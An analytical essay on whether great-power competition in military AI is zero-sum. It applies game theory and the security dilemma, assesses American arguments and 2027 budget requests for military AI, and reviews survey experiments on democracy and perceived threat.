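# Can Great-Power Competition in Military AI Be Managed, or Is It Inherently Zero-Sum?

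## What does it mean to call military AI competition zero-sum?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for targeting, intelligence, command support or cyber operations, or in weapons that select and attack targets themselves. The United States, China and Russia are all developing it, and many analysts call this an arms race. Some go further and call the contest zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. If they are right, any agreement to limit military AI that helped one side would hurt the other, which would then have no reason to sign. Critics reply that the rivals also share some dangers, above all a war that none of them intended, and so have something to bargain over.

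### What armed forces use AI for

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. This is targeting support, in which software finds and labels what is in the video and people decide what to strike. Israel's Harpy, an early and fairly simple autonomous weapon, is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it with no further human order. In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws and write code that exploits them. In a 2016 contest staged by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven computer systems did this to one another while patching their own flaws, with no human players.

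In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, the Peking University scholar Qi (2026) sorts military uses of AI into three levels. On the battlefield, AI shortens the time between spotting a target and firing on it. Across a whole theatre of war, it merges intelligence from many sources and advises commanders, which speeds up both sides' moves and makes a local incident harder to contain. At the strategic level, better reconnaissance might let the stronger side find the nuclear forces the weaker side relies on to retaliate. If the weaker side doubted those forces would survive, it could feel pressure to use them early. Qi sees the most direct competition at the battlefield level and the strongest grounds for cooperation at the strategic level, where a mistake would do both countries the most harm.

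The United States and China are the main competitors, and each regards the other as its chief rival. Russia has a much smaller AI industry, but it also has a vast nuclear arsenal and long experience of drone warfare in Ukraine. Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China, which makes the contest easier to model but somewhat neglects Russia.

### Pure conflict and mixed motives

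"Zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Chess is the standard example, since one player's win is the other's loss. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that international politics is seldom like chess. He considered completely opposed interests a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and "otherwise not even in war". He therefore used "winning" in an unusual sense, to mean doing well by one's own values, which a state can do by bargaining or by avoiding damage that would hurt both sides.

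A situation is zero-sum, or pure conflict, if the two sides rank all the possible outcomes in exactly opposite orders. If they disagree about some pairs of outcomes and agree about others, it is what Schelling called a mixed-motive game. He illustrated the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who are on separate trains, out of contact, each deciding where to get off. If Moriarty wins when they choose the same station and Holmes wins when they choose different ones, the game is zero-sum. If both gain by meeting, but Holmes prefers one station and Moriarty another, the game is mixed-motive, because they disagree about where to meet but agree that meeting is better than missing each other. Zagare, a game theorist who writes on international politics, gives the example of an economic dispute in which two states each want the better terms of trade but both may want to avoid a trade war.

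On Schelling's account, military rivals have common interests within the rivalry itself. People can miss this even after a career in the field. Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been a defence minister in Britain's postwar Labour government. Strachey confessed that before reading Schelling's book he had thought of conflict and common interest as separate things that happened to exist side by side. It is easy to make the same assumption about China and the United States, treating climate or trade as areas of cooperation and weapons as an area of conflict.

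A small table makes the difference exact. Each country either races to build military AI or restrains itself. The first number in each cell is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China, where 4 is best. The numbers are illustrative and show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
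| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains itself, American planners get a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, they get 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is the better choice either way, and the same reasoning leads Chinese planners to race too. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back.

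This game is not zero-sum, even though each side is tempted to race. In a zero-sum game, no outcome can be better for both sides than another, but here mutual restraint is better for both than mutual racing. Neither side can bring about mutual restraint alone, and a side that holds back gets the lowest payoff, 1, if the other races. If the two states face the choice only once, racing is the only rational move, though repeated play can change that.

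Analysts sometimes make a rivalry look more hopeless than it is by leaving out a possible outcome. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives a clear example from a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would happen if only Britain built a line to Seistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. He reckoned that if both built, each would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before, and he concluded that Britain should build. He never considered what would happen if neither built, which on his own reckoning would have left both countries where they were and saved them the money. Russia might not have agreed to hold back, but Nicholson reached his conclusion without considering whether it would.

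### When only the gap matters

A serious argument for the zero-sum view is that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states must watch the gap between their own gains and those of others because no higher authority protects them. A state will therefore turn down an arrangement that would benefit it if it expects its partner to benefit more. If each government cared only about this gap, the table above would become zero-sum, because mutual restraint and mutual racing both leave the two sides level and each side would value only a lead.

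Military power is easy to see as zero-sum. A fast targeting system, for example, is worth having largely because the other side's is slower. Qi presumably has this in mind when he writes that neither country will concede on military AI advantage, "producing a classic zero-sum dynamic". He is right about advantage almost by definition, since two states cannot both be ahead. But advantage is a means to security, and both states can become less secure at once.

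Robert Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, raised a related objection to Grieco while accepting the premises of realism, the school of thought that puts the struggle for power and survival at the centre of international politics. He pointed out that a state may hate to see an ally gain far more than it does from an alliance, but will still join if the alternative is its own destruction. In military AI, then, much depends on how likely the competition is to end in a disaster that both sides would consider the worst outcome.

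### A strait and an accident

Control of the Taiwan Strait comes close to being a zero-sum stake. In a war over Taiwan, either American warships could operate in the strait or China could keep them out, so any AI that improved one side's chances would worsen the other's. Compromise is hard because a half-closed strait is of little use to a navy. But even if the stake itself is zero-sum, a war over it would not be, because both governments would prefer almost any settlement to one that followed a nuclear exchange.

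Accidental escalation is a different kind of problem because nobody gains from it. Suppose a system that sifts satellite and radar data mistakes an exercise for the start of an attack, and commanders with minutes to react believe the warning. A measure that made such an error less likely would help both countries, even if one benefited slightly more. Qi proposes one such measure, a narrow communication channel that officials would use during an AI-related incident to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. This would be a confidence-building measure, a step such as a hotline or notification rule that is meant to reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms.

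Both kinds of stake came up when Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi warned that relations could suffer major setbacks over Taiwan and also called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A week before the meeting, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that the US Treasury secretary had described the plan without saying whether the channel was working yet. The agreement is decent evidence that both leaders see some shared risk, but weaker evidence that they will do much about it.

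A shared danger doesn't guarantee cooperation, either. If the 1s and 2s in the table are swapped, so that mutual racing becomes the worst result for both, the game becomes Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Jervis explains that a player who is sure the other will not back down has to give way, so each tries to look as if it cannot back down. A government might even hand a retaliatory decision to software for this purpose, because nobody can persuade software to drop a threat. A common interest in avoiding disaster therefore gives each side both a reason to negotiate and a way to pressure the other.

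### The security dilemma

Jervis is best known for his account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe, so that it arms in turn. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. British ministers saw clearly that the new German fleet threatened them but often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany. Much military AI can also serve both defense and attack. For example, a system that tracks missile launchers to protect a base can also find them for a first strike.

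The dilemma gets worse when leaders fail to notice it. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. Jervis points out that leaders who reason this way assume everyone can see their weapons are defensive, so they take a rival's objection as evidence that it is planning aggression and as a reason to build more. He adds that extreme differences in values and ideology also worsen the dilemma, because each side has more to lose.

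The pure case involves two states that would both be content with things as they are. Jervis compares it to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which all the hunters like stag best and leave their posts to chase rabbits only because they doubt one another. Swapping the 3s and the 4s in the table produces this case, because mutual restraint becomes each side's first choice. Qi doubts that China and the United States are in this position. He writes that neither wants merely to preserve the status quo and that both hope to use AI to change it in their own favour. If so, reassurance alone will not be enough. But even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each state would exploit the other given the chance, both prefer mutual restraint to racing.

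The rivalry would be harder to manage if one side were an aggressor. Jervis, who did more than most to explain the security dilemma, warns that a government alert to the dilemma is more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. He cites British leaders in the 1930s who, mindful of how the First World War had started, treated Hitler as a statesman with limited grievances.

### Coexistence and managed competition

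Coexistence is a lasting relationship in which rivals keep their own systems and limit the means they use to compete. It does not require friendship, or even much restraint in areas such as trade. Andrew Erickson's *Competitive Coexistence* (2019) proposes a fairly tough version for Washington. The United States would oppose China's harmful behaviour without trying to suppress China wholesale, accept some risk and friction, and hold its ground in contested areas. It would also reduce tensions and pursue shared interests as far as Beijing was willing.

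Managed competition is rivalry that continues under agreed limits, crisis channels or shared rules meant to prevent disaster. In *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from his book *The Avoidable War*, the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd writes that the two governments would have to agree on procedures for handling each other's red lines, such as those over Taiwan. They would also accept full competition in matters short of force, including technology and ideology, and mark out areas for cooperation. Each side would verify the other's compliance by its own means rather than rely on trust. Rudd concedes that such a framework could not stop a premeditated attack, and he expects it to be useful mainly for containing accidents at sea, in the air and in cyberspace.

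Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump at the White House in September that the relationship should have cooperation as its mainstay, with moderate competition and manageable differences. Xi's formula is vaguer than Rudd's and puts cooperation ahead of competition, whereas Rudd and Erickson both assume that the competition will continue.

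### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about military AI often conflate the claims that the rivalry is real, that it is a race with a finish line, and that it is zero-sum. After establishing one of these claims, they often assume the other two.

Hardly anyone disputes that the rivalry is real. Qi calls the competition intense, and Rudd expects both governments to keep seeking long-term primacy even under the framework he recommends. Weapons programmes and military plans are good evidence of this rivalry.

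Evidence of hostility between states is poor evidence that one of them can win a military AI race. Winning requires a point at which a lead becomes large and lasting enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. Without such a point, it is hard to say what winning would mean. Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who later became Biden officials, complained in *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019) that the phrase "strategic competition" left unclear what the competition was over and what it would mean to win. Jervis recounts a similar American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Both camps saw the Soviet Union as a rival, but they disagreed about what a lead would do. That depended on weapons and defences, so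 evidence of Soviet hostility could not settle it.

Whether military AI competition is zero-sum depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. A race with a finish line is not zero-sum if both countries could be ruined along the way by fielding systems they had not properly tested. Qi describes this as the risk that countries will "win the race but lose security". Competition for control of a strait has no finish line, but it can be close to zero-sum at every moment.

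Military AI competition as a whole is therefore zero-sum only if there are no two outcomes that Washington and Beijing would rank in the same order. That is very hard to show, since the possible outcomes include accidental nuclear war. A more defensible hard-line position drops the zero-sum claim and rests on the fear of holding back while the other side races ahead, which is the 1 in the table.

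## How is the case for military AI investment argued?

Most American arguments for spending on military AI appeal to the fear that a rival will pull ahead if the United States holds back. Proponents call the contest a race, seldom a zero-sum game, and argue that coming second would be far worse than competing. Four texts published between 2021 and 2026 contain most of the case: a commission's report, a White House plan, a Pentagon memorandum and a software company's summary of a book by two of its executives. All four are American, partly because the United States debates military spending in public far more than China or Russia does.

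### Four texts

The argument in its present form goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired. Its 2021 *Final Report* warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It said that within a decade China could overtake the United States in AI and American forces could lose their technical edge. Its military argument was mostly that human operators could not respond quickly enough to drone swarms, missile attacks or AI-enabled cyberattacks without AI of their own.

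The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure and trained staff. It also wanted the government to double non-defence funding for AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners called $40 billion a "modest down payment" and foresaw federal spending in the hundreds of billions.

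NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The commissioners argued that nobody could check compliance unless foreign inspectors could read a weapon's code at short notice, which states were unlikely to allow. They also thought Russian and Chinese promises would probably be empty, so a ban would mainly constrain countries that obey international law. But they wanted talks with both rivals about how AI might destabilise a crisis, and research into ways of verifying future limits.

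The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is more confident. Three of Donald Trump's senior advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that the AI race was America's to win and compared it to the space race, which the commissioners had expressly declined to do. They predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of their proposals concern deregulation, data centres and exports. They also proposed AI training for the armed forces, a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, and contracts giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. They wanted tighter controls on chip exports and more effort to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

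In a passage that fits poorly with the rest of the text, the advisers conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. They proposed a DARPA research programme on the problem.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders and officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that AI would redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade, that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "speed wins". He ordered seven projects, each due to produce a first demonstration within six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network builds AI agents to help commanders with everything from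 planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. The others cover simulation, deterrence, office work and access to commercial AI models for three million staff.

Hegseth also required AI companies to deliver new models to the Pentagon within 30 days of public release. New contracts would have to permit "any lawful use", so suppliers could not forbid military uses that the law allows. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law.

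Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, posted the last of the four texts on X in April 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (2026), the post's 22 points summarise *The Technological Republic*, a book by the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. Karp and Zamiska, who address engineers more than legislators, argue that Silicon Valley owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible and should build weapons software rather than more apps. America's adversaries, they write, will not stop to debate whether to build AI weapons, so the open question is who builds them and for what purpose. They also want Americans to consider bringing back conscription, and DW's *Palantir* (2026) adds that they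 want to reverse the postwar disarmament of Germany and Japan.

### Five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together, their texts yield something like this:

1. AI will decide which states have military power.
2. Rivals will build military AI whatever the United States does.
3. A rival's lead would be far worse than an American one, because of the values the rival would impose.
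4. No agreement would bind the rivals.
5. An American lead threatens no peaceful state.

The conclusion is that the United States should invest more and move faster.

In the previous section's payoff table, Premise 2 means that China will race, so American planners must choose between a payoff of 1 for restraint and 2 for racing. Premise 4 rules out mutual restraint, which is worth 3 to each side. Premises 1 and 3 make restraint much worse than a payoff of 1 suggests, because the loser would forfeit military power to a hostile system of government.

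Premise 5 is less obvious, but the argument depends on it. If an American lead set off a security dilemma, Beijing would build more in response, and premise 2 would be false.

The writers divide the work unevenly:

| Premise | NSCAI | White House | Department of War | Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI decides military power | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 2. Rivals will build regardless | Stated in part | Stated in part | Assumed | Stated outright |
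| 3. A rival's values make its lead worse | Stated | Stated in part | Unstated | Stated in part |
| 4. No agreement would bind them | Stated for a ban, with exceptions | Unstated | Unstated | Hinted at |
| 5. An American lead threatens no peaceful state | Hinted at | Unstated | Unstated | Hinted at |

All four texts supply the first premise, though they differ on how much AI will change. Karp and Zamiska go furthest, declaring that the atomic age is ending and that AI will be the basis of a new era of deterrence. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international relations, replies in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild* that the atomic age is not ending and that an AI arms race would not do away with the nuclear one. The Pentagon's spending plans support his view. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) lists $71.4 billion for nuclear forces in fiscal 2027, against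 $53.6 billion for the main drone programme.

Premise 2 claims both that rivals are building military AI and that they would build just as much whatever Washington did. There is good evidence for the first claim. The commissioners pointed to Russian unmanned ground vehicles, which performed poorly in Syria, and to Chinese exports of armed drones such as the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertises as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. The second claim is much harder to show, and the commissioners themselves did not believe it about nuclear command. They urged Washington to declare that only humans may authorise a nuclear launch, and to press Moscow and Beijing for the same pledge. They called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, reasoning that states have less incentive to automate their own launch systems if they are confident that others are not doing so.

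Drezner thinks Karp and Zamiska's version of the second premise sounds like a teenager's excuse that everyone else is doing it. He suggests that a better argument would be that AI greatly strengthens armed forces, though he adds that the technology still has many kinks. He is right that the second premise is not enough on its own, because a rival's decision to build a weapon is a poor reason to copy it if the weapon doesn't work.

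The third premise is strongest in the commission's report. The commission wanted to "safeguard the future of democracy" and build a coalition against authoritarian influence. Trump's advisers wanted international rules that reflect American values. Hegseth doesn't use the premise. He refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but names no country, and he never mentions democracy or autocracy. His reasons for speed would apply equally to a race between two democracies or two dictatorships.

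Only the commissioners argue for premise 4, and their claim is weaker than the premise. They judged that a ban on autonomous weapons could not be verified "at present" but allowed for limits on particular technologies once verification was possible. They also believed that an unverifiable pledge about nuclear launches could still be stabilising. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter adds that China had resisted a strategic dialogue with the United States for nearly a decade but had lately shown signs of wanting formal talks on military AI. Trump's advisers warned against relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies, but they were writing about export controls.

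Nobody argues for premise 5 at any length. Karp and Zamiska come close when they credit American power with an extraordinarily long peace among the great powers, and Drezner mostly agrees. A long peace is some evidence that American strength has not provoked a world war, but it does not show that rivals feel safe. The commissioners hinted that rivals do not, since they expected an American pledge on nuclear launches to have the benefit, among others, of reducing competitors' fears of a surprise American strike using AI.

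The commissioners trusted American weapons because of the care the Pentagon took with them. They cited legal reviews, rigorous testing, and a 2012 directive requiring senior officials to approve an autonomous lethal weapon before development and again before fielding. They found little evidence of equivalent procedures in Russia or China, though they admitted that any such procedures would be secret. Five years later Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers," including testing and certification, where these slow experiments and fielding. He did not repeal the directive, but there is now less evidence of American care to support premise 5 than the commissioners had.

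The commissioners thought the United States was in danger of falling behind, whereas Hegseth wrote that it was ahead and must build on its lead. Both concluded that it should go faster. This is consistent in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also means that evidence about who is ahead cannot count against the conclusion, so the case must be judged on its premises.

### The argument at its strongest

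The strongest case for military AI investment starts with the kinds of combat in which reaction time matters most, such as defending a ship or a base against a swarm of drones, and leaves out global dominance and the clash of values. AI helps in such combat, and China and Russia are working on these uses. Armed forces also need years to collect data, train units and rewrite their tactics, so a country that waits for proof that its rival has succeeded may have no time to respond. For now, inspectors cannot confirm that a drone lacks a given piece of software.

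On this view, building too little military AI is a much worse mistake than building too much, because it risks losing a war rather than wasting money. Someone can make this argument without assuming that the Chinese government is worse than any other, and can still support talks, as the commissioners did.

Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works and where it is vulnerable. Suppose American planners see a one-in-four chance that a rival will field a formidable AI-enabled force, and that meeting it unprepared would cost the equivalent of $1 trillion. The expected cost of holding back is then $250 billion, so a $50 billion programme that removed the danger would be well worth funding.

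If rushing the programme also raises the chance of an accidental war by one percentage point, and such a war would cost $20 trillion, the expected cost of racing rises by $200 billion. That brings it to $250 billion as well, so racing no longer has an advantage. Nobody knows the real figures, but the case for speed depends heavily on the accident risk being small, and a risk too small to measure could overturn it.

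The commissioners took that risk seriously, warning that systems could fail, interact in untested ways or misread signals, and that faster warfare would leave less time to calm a crisis. Hegseth addressed it in one sentence, telling officials to accept "that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant the alignment of AI systems with their makers' intentions, or merely agreement among Pentagon offices, but he gave no evidence for the comparison either way. The strong version of the argument therefore supports buying AI-enabled defences and testing them hard much more than it supports fielding systems before the tests are done.

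### The money

The biggest sign of the argument's influence is the 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office founded in 2025. DAWG took over from Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to buy thousands of cheap drones that commanders could accept losing. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much.

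That multiple exaggerates the growth in spending on autonomous weapons. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons across all its offices. The comparable request for 2027 is about $74 billion, between four and five times as much. The DAWG money is also meant to last several years, and the armed services would run many of the programmes. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and works out how to combine them.

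Nearly all of DAWG's money was to come by an unusual route, reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority without facing a filibuster. The administration wanted $1.5 trillion for defence, and hoped to get about $1.15 trillion through the normal annual bills and the remaining $350 billion through reconciliation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places $53.6 billion for drones in the reconciliation request. Subtracting this from DAWG's $54.6 billion leaves about $1 billion in the ordinary budget.

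The Pentagon divides the $53.6 billion among five areas:

- contested logistics, which means supplying forces under attack;
- collaborative autonomy, in which systems operate together;
- force generation;
- defences against enemy autonomous systems;
- purchases large enough to persuade manufacturers to expand.

It gives no public figure for each area in its budget overview. A good part of the $53.6 billion would evidently buy aircraft, boats or supplies, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as AI spending. A further $20.6 billion would go to other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including drones that fly alongside crewed fighters.

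Congress has so far offered a small fraction of what the Pentagon requested for DAWG. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $1 billion for the group. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* quotes the committee calling the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated". In November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill, described in *Defense, 2027*, with an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the total would be about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted, but nearly 18 times what DAWG received in 2026.

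The rest depends on a reconciliation bill that looks very unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Trump has since insisted that his $1.5 trillion cannot be cut. By early December neither committee's bill had become law, and the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

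Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that without reconciliation funds "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports that he may favour cheap autonomous weapons over elaborate ones if he has to choose. The Pentagon is planning a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command for October 2027, but its prospects in Congress also look doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

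The Senate Appropriations Committee disagrees with the White House about how to finance the competition in military AI, but accepts that it has to be financed. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly aligned adversaries and criticises the Pentagon for being slow to buy innovative technology. The committee objects to paying for long-term needs with one-off money, and notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation package, the Pentagon had committed only half of the package's defence funds.

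### Who gains from the argument

Some of the people who argue for military AI investment stand to profit from it. When the draft appeared, ACS's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* noted that the commission included, besides Schmidt, Andy Jassy, who built Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Both companies sell computing power, and the commissioners recommended a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing. Palantir has a more direct interest, since its customers include the US Army, the CIA and the immigration enforcement agency. DW reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, supplied data for numerous airstrikes during the war against Iran.

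None of this refutes the argument. People who build AI for a living know things about it that others don't, and a premise can be true even if somebody profits from people believing it. The critics have commitments too. The BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* quotes the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as calling the commission's report "shocking and frightening".

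Karp and Zamiska have a commercial interest in their claim that hard power will depend on software, but the claim has fairly good support from people who do not share that interest. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon planner, drew a similar lesson from Ukraine, where he said drones and the defences against them change within weeks. He had an interest too, because he was defending a budget request, but anyone can study the fighting in Ukraine.

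The 22 points also serve a purpose inside the industry, because an engineer who believes that AI weapons are coming anyway has less reason to refuse to build them. Thirteen former Palantir employees criticised the company's work for the Trump administration in a 2025 letter, and Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over the Maven work, which supports the belief that the weapons are coming anyway. But one American company was replacing another on a contract that the Pentagon still wanted to fill, so the case is no evidence about whether Beijing would build less if Washington did.

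## Does the case depend on a contest between value systems?

Two of the five premises behind the American case for military AI concern values: that a rival's lead would be far worse than an American one, and that an American lead threatens no peaceful state. People who accept both tend to present the rivalry as a struggle between democracy and autocracy that one side must win. This framing is common, but the whole case does not depend on it, since someone who sees no moral difference between Washington and Beijing can still recommend buying AI weapons. The framing matters more for deciding how much military AI is enough and what a government may offer a rival in return for restraint.

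### What values add to an argument about weapons

Beliefs about a rival's political system can lead analysts to treat the rival's capability as a threat. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but American planners don't prepare for a British attack because they are confident that no British government would order one. By contrast, an analyst who believes that autocracies are aggressive by nature can go from "China has a new drone" to "China will use it against us" without studying what Chinese leaders want.

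The framing also makes relative gains matter more. Joseph Grieco put his argument about them into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, U is how much the state likes the deal overall, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. Grieco expected k to be low between close allies and high between enemies.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint (3 each) and mutual racing (2 each) both give the two sides equal payoffs, so k has no effect, and both sides prefer restraint however much they dislike each other. But if an agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 3.5 to China, the United States values it at 3 − 0.5k. Once k is above 2, that is less than 2, and the United States would rather race. Being cheated also becomes much worse, since the American payoff from holding back while China races falls from 1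 to −5 when k is 2. Hostility between political systems therefore leaves room for an even agreement, but almost any real agreement would be somewhat uneven because the two countries' forces differ so much.

People can also come to see their own country's superiority as harmless, as Senator Connally saw the NATO treaty. Americans who think this way see a US lead in AI as protection for everyone and a Chinese objection to it as a sign of guilt.

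Finally, the framing can make compromise look like betrayal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. His practical reason for opposing the sales is that chips are the main bottleneck in building advanced AI. But a negotiator might ask what China would give up in return for some chips, and the comparison makes that question sound indecent.

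### What voters fear

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, used experiments in American and British opinion polls to test the link between political systems and perceived threat. Respondents read about an unnamed country that was close to building nuclear weapons, described to some as a democracy and to others as not a democracy, and were asked whether they would support a military strike against it. In the United States, about 53 per cent supported striking the autocracy and 42 per cent the democracy. In Britain, the figures were about 34 and 21 per cent. Respondents found the democracy less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack. Their expectations about a strike's cost or chance of failure explained little of the difference in support.

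The weapons programme was the same in both versions, so the political label alone made it more or less frightening. Democracies rarely if ever fight one another, so the label may be a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing else about a country, but governments know a great deal else about China. Four in ten Americans would still have bombed a democracy, which suggests that many people fear a dangerous weapon whoever has it.

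Race offers another possible explanation. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, argued that Americans are reluctant to attack democracies because they imagine them as mostly white. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed their critics' data and found little support for this. Describing the country as a democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 on the survey's scale when the survey did not mention race and by 0.25 when it did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second, larger survey came closer to supporting the racial explanation, but its result fell just short of statistical significance. Tomz and Weeks were defending their own earlier finding, but the reanalysis looks sound and the democracy effect seems to be real.

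A large survey experiment in China, reported in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, found that the Chinese public, like the publics of democracies, is reluctant to use force against democracies. This is hard to explain if the reluctance comes from loyalty among free peoples. It also suggests that ordinary Chinese people do not regard democracy itself as an enemy, though they have little say in Chinese policy.

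Another problem with the premise that an American lead threatens nobody peaceful is that Americans and Chinese people find it hard to see how their own country's arming looks from the other side. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in the two countries and found that both publics think in ways that feed a security dilemma. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the other side's point of view. It helped less than scholars had assumed, and could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their own country's identity or goals.

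Reminding people of other reassuring facts doesn't seem to work much better. Bell and Quek prompted respondents to think about four things that should in theory calm a security dilemma: whether one can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, trade between the countries, nuclear deterrence, and how each side's fears feed the other's. None readily reduced threat perceptions between the United States and China. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports experiments in which nearly 5,000 Americans judged a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Asking some of them to take the view of a Chinese or Indian leader had mixed effects on their support for the treaty.

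All of these experiments tested members of the public rather than the officials who write defence budgets. Officials know more, but they may not be calmer. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy found that a sense that their own state is powerful makes people see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling. He drew on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the writings of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. If he is right, a country with a commanding lead in military AI might feel less safe than its planners expect.

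### An alliance of democracies

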